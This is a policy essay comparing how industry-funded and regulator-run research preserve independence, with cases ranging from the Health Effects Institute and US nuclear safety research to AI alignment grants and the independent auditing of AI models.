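Some governments use industry money for research that the companies do not run. The Health Effects Institute in the United States studies air pollution with money from the EPA and vehicle makers. Italy charges drug companies a levy on promotion and spends part of it on clinical trials. The United States charges tobacco companies fees that pay for government research on tobacco.

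| | Health Effects Institute | Italian levy | US tobacco fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | EPA and vehicle makers, voluntarily | Drug companies, by law | Tobacco companies, by law |
| **Who chooses the question** | The institute, after consulting its sponsors | The medicines agency sets the themes and researchers propose studies | Government agencies and the researchers they fund |
| **Who does the work** | Mostly university researchers | Mostly hospitals and universities | Government scientists, contractors and universities |
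| **Who holds the data or product** | Mostly researchers and public bodies | Researchers hold the trial data, and many of the drugs are on sale | Government holds the survey data, and the products are on sale |
| **Who decides on publication** | The institute, which publishes all results | Researchers and the agency, not the companies | Government scientists and grantees |

### The Health Effects Institute

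The Health Effects Institute opened in 1980, after the head of the EPA and the chief executives of vehicle companies looked for a way to produce science that both sides could trust. By 1986, the EPA and 24 manufacturers were paying for 49 projects at an estimated cost of $15 million, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*.

The EPA and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the members of the Health Effects Institute's board, but they have much less say after that. The board appoints one committee to select studies and another to review the results, and it does not need the sponsors' approval for either. According to a federal award record on HigherGov, researchers compete for the money, outside scientists assess their proposals, the research committee makes its selection and the board gives final approval. The institute publishes both positive and negative findings, each with a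 commentary by the review committee on the study's strengths and weaknesses.

The sponsors keep some influence over which questions the institute studies, because it consults them when it writes its five-year research plan. That seems hard to avoid if the research is to be useful to a regulator, but it gives the vehicle makers a chance to steer the institute away from a subject.

The Health Effects Institute's best-known work is a re-analysis, published in 2000, of the disputed Harvard Six Cities study and a similar American Cancer Society study. The re-analysis confirmed the original finding of a link between fine particles and death rates, without exposing participants' private records. Vehicle makers would presumably have preferred a result that weakened the case for tighter air pollution limits.

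More recent studies have also reached conclusions that some supporters of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) may not have liked. The *HEI Annual Report 2025* describes one study that found national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, and another that found oil and gas operations were the main source of air pollution around the sites it covered. ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, both help fund HEI.

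The sponsors do not seem able to suppress unwelcome results. It is much harder to tell whether they have kept the institute from studying certain questions, because a study that nobody proposes leaves no record.

The Health Effects Institute is vulnerable because its sponsors can stop paying. Its *HEI Sponsors* describes the funding from the EPA and vehicle makers as typically balanced, but in the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry gave about $5.3 million. The EPA also paid $5.1 million under contracts for energy research, so it still provided more than half of the institute's total income of $13.3 million. The institute spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year. In September 2025, the EPA awarded it a new grant of $15 million over five years.

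### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Drug companies in Italy must declare what they spend on promotion, excluding staff costs, and pay a percentage of it to the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA). According to AIFA's *Independent clinical research*, part of the money from a 5% contribution funds non-commercial studies, including research on rare diseases, drug safety and how one medicine compares with another. The total contribution has since risen to 7%, according to AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution* (2025).

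One of the trials compared two treatments for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. Doctors had treated it for almost three decades with azathioprine, a cheap pill that suppresses the immune system, before largely switching to beta interferons, which patients inject. Nobody had conclusively compared the two, and the makers of interferons had little to gain from a comparison.

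*Azathioprine versus Beta Interferons for Relapsing-Remitting Multiple Sclerosis* (Massacesi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2014) reported a trial in which 30 Italian centres randomly assigned 150 patients to one of the two treatments. Over two years, patients on azathioprine averaged 0.26 relapses a year, compared with 0.39 on interferons. The researchers had decided in advance to count azathioprine as no worse if its relapse rate was reliably below 1.23 times the rate on interferons. The ratio was 0.67, with an upper confidence limit of 0.96. The two groups developed new brain lesions at similar rates. But 20.3% of patients on azathioprine stopped taking it because of side effects, compared with 7.8% of those on interferons.

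The trial was independent of the drug companies, but a change in public policy left it much smaller than planned. The researchers wanted 360 patients, all with at least two relapses in the previous two years. During recruitment, the Italian health service began to pay for interferons after a patient's first attack, and far fewer people then qualified. The patients also knew which drug they were taking, though the neurologists who examined them did not, and the main analysis left out 23 people who did not complete the follow-up. Azathioprine still passed the test, but doctors would want a larger trial before relying on the exact numbers.

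The programme is still running. AIFA (2025) received 100 proposals for €17.8 million of funding in its first call of 2025, on rare diseases. A second call offered €20 million for research on antibiotic resistance and on precision medicine, which matches treatments to a patient's biology. AIFA (2025) announced in November 2025 that this call had drawn more than 100 proposals.

It makes sense to base the levy on promotion, since promotion gives doctors the company's side of the story and the trials can supply another. Oddly, though, the money available for research is then proportional to how much the companies spend on promotion.

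### US tobacco fees

A 2009 law gave the FDA the power to regulate tobacco products and made the industry pay for it. The FDA charges fees to manufacturers and importers of cigarettes, cigars and some other tobacco products, mainly in proportion to their market share. The law fixed the total at $712 million a year from fiscal year 2019 onward, so the FDA does not lose money when people stop smoking, but inflation gradually reduces what the fees can buy. The law did not include e-cigarettes among the products subject to fees, so cigarette companies have paid for much of the FDA's work on these competing products.

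The fees cover inspections, product reviews and public campaigns as well as research. The FDA funds much of the research through the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The best-known project is the Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health study, which began in 2013 with about 46,000 people and has interviewed participants repeatedly to track their habits and health. In its first round, about 28% of adults used at least one tobacco product, and roughly 40% of those users used more than one. Regulators need to know how many people use more than one product because someone who takes up e-cigarettes without giving up cigarettes may not benefit much. Outside scientists can apply to use the data.

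Tobacco companies provide all the money for this research because the law requires it, much as they pay other taxes, but they do not choose the questions, run the survey or approve the papers. Of the three arrangements, this one gives the companies the least control over the research.

When industry fees fund a government agency, the government still has a great deal of control over it. In April 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services removed the head of the FDA's tobacco centre and laid off many of the centre's staff, even though industry fees had been paying their salaries.

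### The UK Alignment Project

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK's AISI runs the Alignment Project, which gives researchers grants, computing power and advice from AISI's scientists. In February 2026, the UK government announced that the fund had more than £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. A second round was due that summer.

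OpenAI is providing £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as supporters, along with public research funders and philanthropic organisations.

The project has an expert advisory board, which the government says leads it. Most members work at universities. One member, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. People with such jobs may well be among the best judges of a proposal, but a researcher whose proposal aims to expose a weakness in OpenAI's methods might reasonably ask whether they will help judge it.

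The government's announcement names the funders and advisers but does not specify who makes the final decision on each grant, when a board member has to step aside, or whether a company that gives money can see a paper before publication or delay its release. Those rules matter more to the project's independence than OpenAI's exact share of the money.

The conflict of interest is also milder here than in testing a finished product. OpenAI would benefit from an alignment method that works, so it has good reason to want honest findings about whether one does. It has less reason to welcome research suggesting that no known method is good enough for the models it already sells.

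### Model credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government will contribute £100 million. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reproduces the official description of the companies' commitments. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, which pay for use of its models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to its models and technical support. Both will give the lab "trusted access", which in OpenAI's case covers its most capable relevant models. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and also hopes to offer access to its models.

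On paper, the companies are therefore contributing up to twice as much as the public. But £100 million in credits is worth less than £100 million in cash, because the lab can't use OpenAI's credits to pay a biologist, buy a freezer or test Anthropic's model. If a company charges more for its models than they cost to run, as it presumably hopes to, the credits also cost it less than their stated value.

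A company that pays for research with credits keeps control of the product the lab is using. A company that gives cash has no further part in the research once the money arrives, but one that gives credits has to keep its model available until the work ends. It may also be able to see how the lab uses the model, unless the two sides agree otherwise.

The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government has promised more details about that committee. The official description does not cover who will allocate the credits, on what terms a company could withdraw access, or who will approve publications. There can be good reasons, unrelated to a company's interests, to withhold some biological research, which makes it more important to settle in advance who decides.

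The lab also needs to manage close ties between the government and its partners. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's former AI adviser, welcoming the plan on behalf of Anthropic.

The lab's ties to industry would matter a lot if it studied whether its partners' models make it easier to build a biological weapon. It could well do so, since its remit includes risks "enabled by advances in AI". Those ties matter much less when the lab uses a model to design a vaccine, because laboratory experiments and clinical trials will show whether the vaccine works.

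### Paying for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator

AI companies already hire or invite outsiders to test their models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors trusted the ratings.

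A company that chooses its evaluators can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any one evaluator has a 20% chance of missing. If the company commissions three evaluations and publishes only the most favourable, there is a 49% chance that at least one evaluator will miss the flaw, assuming their errors are independent. The public would then see one report from a respected organisation that found no serious flaw, and would not know about the other two.

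Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing jobs. They consider it urgent to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

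Kalkar and colleagues propose having AI systems evaluated by independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that check whether a system meets set requirements. The law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, with fees that depend on how much evaluation they need. An administrator with no company representatives would run the fund. For each evaluation, the organisations would submit plans setting out the question, the methods and the access they need. The administrator would choose among the plans and pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings. The company being evaluated could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

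Under the proposal, an arbitrator would also settle disputes over what the company has to show, and an evaluator who did not see enough could report that the evidence was insufficient. Without this option, a company might do better by hiding a problem than by letting the evaluator find it. The company and a supervisory body would get the full report, while the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. The company could not suppress the findings, but outside scientists would have little to check.

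US lawmakers have begun to adopt parts of this approach. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have annual audits from 2028 by auditors who are financially independent of them. California has created an official status for verification organisations but does not require companies to use one. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce.

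Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan do not exist yet. They also have an interest in the plan, since they work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which would probably get more work under such a law. A common fund would not solve every problem of independence. There are few qualified evaluators, and many of them move in the same social circles as the people who build the models and share their ideas about which risks matter.

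### Whether any industry money is too much

Given the evidence on funding effects, some people will conclude that safety research should take no industry money. Few readers will study a research institute's rules before deciding whether to trust it, and many will notice only that a car company paid. The rules may also work less well than they appear to, because a committee member can worry about next year's budget without ever speaking to a sponsor. And the company can point to its funding whenever someone asks about safety.

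The main reply is that public money alone may not be enough. Industry provided about 40% of the Health Effects Institute's income in the year to June 2025, and the institute's public funding was insecure because the EPA's main grants had just fallen by almost half. AISI's budget is small next to what the largest AI companies spend. Kalkar and colleagues make a separate argument about fairness, that companies should pay for checking the risks they create and profit from.

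Most research on funding effects sorts studies by sponsor, so it provides little evidence about what happens when companies pay but cannot choose the question, the researchers or the result. The objection to industry funding is strong when a company makes a voluntary gift to the people who test its products, but much weaker when it pays a compulsory fee, like the one for tobacco or the licence fees that fund much of US nuclear regulation. A government that refused such fees would still collect ordinary taxes from the same companies.

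A compulsory fee needs a law, but companies are already offering money voluntarily. A gift protects researchers' independence better if the company can't take it back. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. If Meta dislikes a ruling, it can't withdraw that money, but the board still depends on the company for more when the trust runs low. Model credits are harder to protect because, even if a company can't revoke them, researchers can use them only while it keeps running the model.

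## Why some regulators run their own research

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets most of its money from fees on the companies it licenses, but it chooses its own research. Congress gave it a research office in 1974, after a long dispute over whether one agency should both promote nuclear power and judge its safety.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage companies to build power reactors and to ensure they were safe. The AEC division that developed new reactors controlled most of the safety research, and its director gave priority to the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses.

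A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 7% of full power, because the used fuel is still radioactive. If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water turns to steam and escapes. Emergency systems then have to force new water into the core before the metal tubes around the fuel overheat. In late 1970, engineers at an Atomic Energy Commission site in Idaho tested this process on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

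The test did not prove that a real system would fail, since steam and water behave differently in a much larger vessel. But the case that real systems would work rested on computer calculations that nobody had checked against an experiment in a working reactor. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 and opened public hearings the following January. The hearings took up about 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Opponents led by the Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined the agency's witnesses, and some engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they too had doubts about the calculations. The final rule, adopted at the end of 1973, lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and made companies use pessimistic assumptions.

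The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the new NRC took over licensing and regulation, along with research for "confirmatory assessment" of safety. Developing nuclear power became the job of a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Act also set up an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC. The NRC's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* says Congress wanted the regulator to have "an independent capability for developing and analyzing technical information".

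### What the research office does

The office mainly does confirmatory research, which checks a company's safety claims, and anticipatory research, which prepares for questions that no applicant has yet raised.

Much of the confirmatory work uses computer codes, which are large programs that simulate accidents. A company that wants to change its fuel, for example, submits its own calculation of how hot the fuel would get if a pipe broke. NRC staff can build a separate model of the plant in the agency's code, simulate the same accident and compare the results. If the results differ, the staff know which assumptions to ask about. The NRC has codes for steam and water flow, fuel behaviour, crack growth, core melting and the spread of radiation outside the plant.

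The reliability of a computer code that predicts reactor accidents depends on the experiments behind it. After 1974 the NRC paid for a series of tests at a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho, where engineers deliberately let the cooling water escape from a working core. In the first such test, in December 1978, the emergency water reached the core and the fuel stayed much cooler than the pessimistic calculations had predicted. In 1988 the NRC drew on this and other research to change the cooling rule, allowing companies to use realistic calculations if they also estimated the uncertainty in the results.

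The NRC's work on ageing plants is a good example of anticipatory research. In the mid-1980s, the agency began studying how pumps, cables and other parts wear out. The first application to run a plant beyond its original 40-year licence came in 1998, and the agency now reviews applications to run plants for up to 80 years. For 2027 it plans work on very small reactors, floating plants moored in port and factory-built reactors.

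The research also provides the NRC with staff who can tell whether a company's argument is sound. In the NRC's *Briefing on Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (RES) Programs and Performance* (2001), Dana Powers, a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of outside experts, gave the example of corrosion. Industry has the main responsibility for preventing corrosion, so the NRC does not need to lead the field, but it needs enough research of its own to understand what the companies propose.

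The office rarely does experiments itself. In 1986 the National Research Council found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did "virtually no" research in-house and contracted for almost all of it, mostly with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The NRC chooses the question, pays for the work and interprets the results, but the researchers often work at laboratories that also help the department develop reactors. Congress intended the NRC to use these laboratories because they already had expensive equipment that the NRC would otherwise have had to buy.

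A research office can also focus its studies on the wrong kind of accident. Before 1979, the NRC's research concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The Three Mile Island accident that year began with a minor fault and a relief valve that stuck open. Operators then misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Seven years later, according to the National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, the NRC's research budget still included almost nothing for human factors, the study of how people make mistakes with machines.

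### How research changed the rule on brittle reactor vessels

In March 1978 a worker replacing a light bulb at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California dropped it into a control panel. This caused a short circuit that cut power to some of the instruments, and the control systems responded to false readings. The reactor cooled by about 300°F in roughly an hour while the pressure inside stayed high.

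Pressurised thermal shock occurs when cold water hits the hot inner wall of the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core while the vessel is under high pressure. The wall is about eight inches thick, and years of neutron bombardment make it more brittle. The cooled surface cannot shrink freely because the steel behind it is still hot, and the resulting tension pulls open any small crack. The pressure adds to the strain. A crack that went right through the wall could leave the core without water, and no emergency system could be relied on to refill the broken vessel.

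Rancho Seco's vessel was still fairly new and did not crack. The NRC needed to know how brittle a vessel could get before an event like this became too dangerous. It could not find out by testing a working reactor, so researchers working for it at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee made cracks in thick steel cylinders, chilled the steel suddenly and measured how far the cracks ran.

In 1985 the NRC set a limit on the temperature below which a reactor vessel's steel turns brittle. This temperature rises as the vessel ages. The limit was 270°F for plates and vertical welds, and 300°F for welds running around the vessel. An owner who expected a vessel to exceed the limit had to reduce the neutron bombardment or show by further analysis that the vessel was safe.

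The 1985 limit made pessimistic assumptions wherever data were missing. By the late 1990s some owners were worried that their vessels would reach it before the plants were otherwise worn out, so the research office started again with better data. It studied three plants in detail and divided the problem into three calculations:

- how often each kind of sudden cooling would happen
- what the temperature and pressure at the vessel wall would then be
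- how likely a crack would be to go through the wall

Multiplying the yearly frequency of each kind of event by its chance of breaking the vessel, then adding the results, gives the yearly risk of a break. For example, an event that happened once in 1,000 years of operation and had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking the vessel would contribute one break in 10 million years.

Earlier calculations had placed every flaw on the vessel's inner surface, where the stress is greatest. Researchers cut up and scanned steel from vessels that had never gone into service and found that most of the flaws were small and buried inside the metal. This was a major reason the risk turned out to be much lower than the NRC had thought. In 2010 the NRC adopted an alternative rule that allows more brittleness if the owner inspects the vessel and shows that its flaws fit the rule's assumptions. The rule aims to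 keep the chance of a crack through the wall below about one in a million per year for each reactor.

Powers told the commissioners in 2001, while this work was under way, that it was one of the best examples he had seen of specialists from different fields working together. The industry cooperated, supplied plant data, and benefited from the looser limit. If the plant owners had done the whole analysis, the NRC would have had to decide whether to relax a safety limit by relying on analysis from the companies that wanted it relaxed.

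### The 1986 rules on who should pay

By 1986 the NRC's research was in trouble. Its budget had fallen in each of the previous five years, and the Reagan administration thought that industry should do more. The National Research Council recommended that the government keep funding safety research but that industry pay for a larger share of it. It gave five rules for deciding who should pay and who should choose the questions:

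1. If industry is the main beneficiary, industry should normally pay.
2. If society would gain more from the research than industry would, the government should contribute.
3. Industry should pay for much of the research that the NRC needs for regulation. The NRC should pay when this is necessary to protect its independence, get results in time or explore a very uncertain issue.
4. Whoever pays should help to set the agenda.
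5. Researchers and independent experts should help to set it too.

The first two rules follow from the usual reasons companies underinvest in research. They can be hard to apply, because the same study of how a valve fails may help the owner run the plant more cheaply and help the NRC write a regulation. The Council admitted that it is often impossible to say in advance who will benefit, especially from basic research.

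The third rule sets out when a regulator should pay for research itself. One condition is the need for independence. The Council's example was emergency planning, where the NRC and the industry disagreed about how much preparation a plant needed. A company that thinks a precaution is unnecessary has little reason to look hard for evidence that it is needed. Timing also matters, because a company may be in no hurry to finish a study that could lead to new requirements. Great uncertainty matters because the NRC cannot order a study if nobody yet knows what to study.

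Regulators and companies often disagree, so the need for independence could justify almost any government study. The Council avoided this conclusion by arguing that the NRC could stay independent while ordering far more research from companies, as Canadian regulators and the FDA already did. To stay independent, the NRC would need to see the raw data, keep enough expertise to judge them, have access to the companies' facilities, and have outside experts review the results.

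Under this arrangement, the NRC would decide which safety issues needed research, and the companies would propose and design the projects, preferably after consulting the NRC. Each owner would pay for research on its own reactor, and owners would share the cost of research on common problems. This would leave industry with a lot of control, because access to the raw data afterwards would not change how the projects had been designed.

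The NRC could also run joint projects with industry, but these had a mixed record. Companies tended to offer as little as they could, for fear of provoking new requirements, and the NRC suspected them of stalling. Repeated meetings held up some projects. Others had gone well, so the Council still wanted more joint projects.

For new kinds of reactor, the Council thought the NRC had to pay at first, because it would need to work out safety standards before there was any licence applicant to charge. Once companies applied, the NRC could recover part of the cost.

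The Council harshly criticized how the NRC managed its research. Fewer and fewer of the senior staff had done research themselves. The long-range plan mostly described projects already under way. Staff who licensed reactors took little interest in the research office's work and apparently did not read, or could not use, the summaries it sent them. The Council proposed that people in the two offices meet at least once a week to discuss their work.

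### The 2001 expert panel

In 2000 the NRC asked 17 people from industry, universities, government and public interest groups to review its research. Kenneth Rogers, a former commissioner, chaired the panel. Each member wrote a separate statement rather than trying to agree on a single report, and an NRC employee summarised the most common views. The summary therefore reports widely shared opinions, not the findings of a formal inquiry.

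The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, asked the panel whether the agency was spending enough, doing the right research and using the right people. Rogers reported in May 2001 that the agency was falling short to some extent on all three.

The panel estimated that research was underfunded by $4 million to $12 million a year. It based this figure on how the office ranked its projects and which ones the office could not fund, because it thought a comparison with earlier, larger budgets would prove little. Using the rankings is more sensible, but it depends on the office's own list of what it wanted to do.

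Anticipatory research was the weakest part of the programme. The office spent 10% to 20% of its budget on emerging issues, which the panel thought was too little. Most of the work began when another NRC office needed an answer for a current decision and requested research. Requested research is more likely to be used, which addresses the Council's 1986 complaint, but staff who are busy with current applications are unlikely to ask about reactors that haven't been designed yet.

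The panel's summary of its first round of meetings described the mix of confirmatory and anticipatory research as apparently reasonable, but its later briefing was more critical. This may be because the members had asked for detailed information on budgets and projects after the first round.

The panel found that it was becoming harder for the NRC to rely entirely on the national laboratories. Their test facilities were getting old and expensive to run, and some were closing. The panel recommended making it easier to hire the best-qualified organisation, whether or not that was a national laboratory, and using universities for anticipatory work. It also wanted more joint research with industry. Members discussed at length whether the NRC could use other people's data and remain independent, and several concluded that it could if it helped plan the research from the start.

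### Who pays now, and what the reforms have changed

In the early 1980s the NRC spent roughly $200 million a year on research. The amounts in its recent budgets are much smaller, even before allowing for inflation:

| Financial year | Research budget | Research staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $64.2 million | 191 |
| 2026, enacted | $66.2 million | 163 |
| 2027, requested | $54.8 million | 141 |

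These totals add up the research lines in each of the NRC's programmes. The 2027 budget request would cut the NRC's research by 17% and its overall budget by 8%. Some decline in research since the 1980s is reasonable, because the big experiments on emergency cooling are over and the NRC still has the results. But that is a much weaker reason for a 17% cut in one year, when companies are bringing the NRC unfamiliar designs.

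Licence and inspection fees would cover about $756 million of the NRC's $892 million budget request. A company pays directly for the review of its application, while the annual fees that licence holders share cover most research. The fees are compulsory, but the companies have a reason to lobby for a smaller research programme.

Fees also raise a problem of fairness, because they can make the owner of a 40-year-old plant pay for research on a rival's new reactor. Several members of the 2001 panel thought that general taxes should pay for all anticipatory research. Congress has since moved partly in that direction by excluding from the fees the costs of preparing rules and technical tools for advanced reactors. The NRC asked for $14.7 million for this work in 2027, down from about $19 million.

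Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the agency announced a large reorganisation in response. The research office survived, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026) explains that the NRC cannot abolish an office that Congress created by law. But the law gives the commissioners wide freedom to choose what the office studies. The NRC now classes it as a support office, plans to "right-size" its programme and wants it to make more use of Energy Department research. The office has also taken over the agency's technical training, according to NRC's *Changes Ahead*.

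One of the larger cuts in the 2027 request is to anticipatory research, which loses $4 million and 10 staff for work on advanced reactors, including computer models, fusion, digital controls and cyber security. The NRC says that the commissioners told the office to narrow its research, and that the agency needs to move resources to licensing, where it expects more applications. Moving people from research to reviews makes sense as designs arrive, but reviewers will have fewer tools of their own for checking those designs.

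In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that would end the Advisory Committee's review, every three years, of the agency's safety research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency gets significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because the commissioners can still ask the committee for a review. In 1986 the National Research Council wanted to relieve the committee of a similar duty because its reviews had had no apparent effect. But the Council also wanted a separate group of independent advisers, and the 2001 panel recommended a broad outside review every two or three years.

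### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Car makers in the United States test their own models for pollution and send the results to the EPA, which must certify a model before the company can sell it. The company puts the car on rollers in a laboratory, and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The EPA repeats some of the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. California's Air Resources Board has its own laboratory near Los Angeles.

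From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the car controlled its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, but it mostly did not do so on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, found the first evidence almost by accident. It wanted to use diesel cars sold in America, where limits were stricter, to show European regulators that diesels could be clean. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads in 2013. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly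 stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the standard test in California's laboratory.

The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled about 500,000 cars to install new software. California's engineers then tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high on the road, so they tried different driving patterns in the laboratory. The more the pattern differed from the standard test, the worse the emissions got. The EPA and California told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it could explain the results, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat the test.

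A better audit of the certification data would not have caught Volkswagen. The measurements were real, and anyone who repeated the standard test would have got the same answer. Regulators needed to have the car itself and to run a test that the company had not prepared for. (The software was hidden in the car, but reading it would have been much harder than driving.)

The regulators had certified these cars for years, but a small outside project found the problem before either agency's laboratory did. At the time, the EPA used its portable instruments mainly on heavy trucks. But the university had no way to make Volkswagen answer. California's laboratory could rule out the company's excuses one by one, and the two agencies could keep the next year's cars off the market. Soon afterwards, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such software, without describing the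 tests in advance.

### Why the FDA seldom runs drug trials

The FDA regulates products that can kill people, and it has its own scientists and laboratories. One of its laboratories ran the main rat study in the government's research on the chemical BPA. But the FDA almost never runs the large trials that show whether a new drug works. Drug companies run those trials, and the FDA checks their data.

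Cost is one reason only some regulators run their own research. Moore, Zhang and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018 that the main trials behind a new drug cost a median of $19 million each. The NRC's whole research budget for 2026 would pay for three such trials. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so repeating two trials for each would cost around $1.9 billion, not counting the drugs that fail.

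The number of different products a regulator oversees matters even more. The United States has 95 operating power reactors, all of two basic types, so a study of brittle steel or overheated fuel can help the NRC regulate dozens of plants for decades. A trial of one antidepressant shows very little about a drug for multiple sclerosis. If the FDA ran its own trials, it would need new ones for each product.

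The FDA also has strong legal power over data. It usually comments on the plans for the main trials before they begin, and it can inspect the clinics that ran them. It can also re-analyse the patients' results instead of repeating a trial, as it did with the antidepressant trials.

Legal power cannot be the whole explanation, because the NRC can also refuse a licence and demand data. The FDA and the NRC need different kinds of evidence. A drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug, though it may be too small or too short to find rare harms. No company can run a trial of reactor meltdowns, so the NRC has to use models and partial experiments to judge an accident that has probably never happened at the plant in question. Having its own model makes it easier for the NRC to challenge a company's model. In the Volkswagen case, the EPA had the legal power and the data, but the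 data showed how the car behaved in a test, not on the road.

The FDA does its own research where company trials are weakest. It uses a system called Sentinel to search the insurance and medical records of millions of patients for rare harms from drugs already on sale. It can also order a company to do a new safety study, but a 2007 law requires it to conclude first that reports of side effects and its own monitoring would not be enough. The FDA's method works badly when no company has applied for approval of a drug for a particular use, as with Avastin for eye disease.

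### Whether the research duplicates industry's

Reactor owners pay for their own safety studies and, through fees, for the NRC's, so they can reasonably ask why they should pay twice for the same answer. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has made a similar argument about other government research. According to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, he told senators in May 2026 that if an Energy Department project had already tested a fuel, the NRC was "not going to recreate that".

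The objection is valid when the regulator would repeat an expensive experiment that it can check another way. If NRC staff can see the raw data from a fuel test and judge that the test was sound, a second test will usually add little. The money would be better spent on a question that nobody has studied. The objection hardly applies to anticipatory research, which addresses questions that no applicant has raised yet.

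Confirmatory research is partly meant to duplicate a company's work, and a second calculation costs much less than a second experiment. Suppose the company's calculation has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's has a 20% chance. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 2% of the time, so even a less accurate check removes most of the risk. If both calculations use the same code or depend on the same flawed experiment, they will tend to fail together, and the chance that both miss the flaw could be as high as 10%. The check is therefore worth paying for only if it differs enough from the original.

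The same reasoning applies to a rule the NRC completed in October 2026, which lets applicants for commercial licences reuse analyses and test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, supporters such as the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission described the usual route to a licence as slow and expensive. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy bodies, worried that some of the data could be classified and that the departments might accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that its safety requirements had not changed.

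The NRC has always relied on the Energy Department's laboratories, so using the department's work does not depart from the 1974 Act. But paying a laboratory to answer the regulator's question is different from accepting results from a project meant to get a new reactor running. The department inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power. Its data may be good, but someone at the NRC has to be able to judge that, and Nieh did not directly answer senators who asked how the agency would do so. At the same hearing, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and had hired 59.

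## Political control of government research

A regulator that does its own research relies less on the companies it regulates but more on the government that funds it, which has interests of its own. The government may want an industry to grow, as when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. It may also want to please voters or justify a ruling it has already made.

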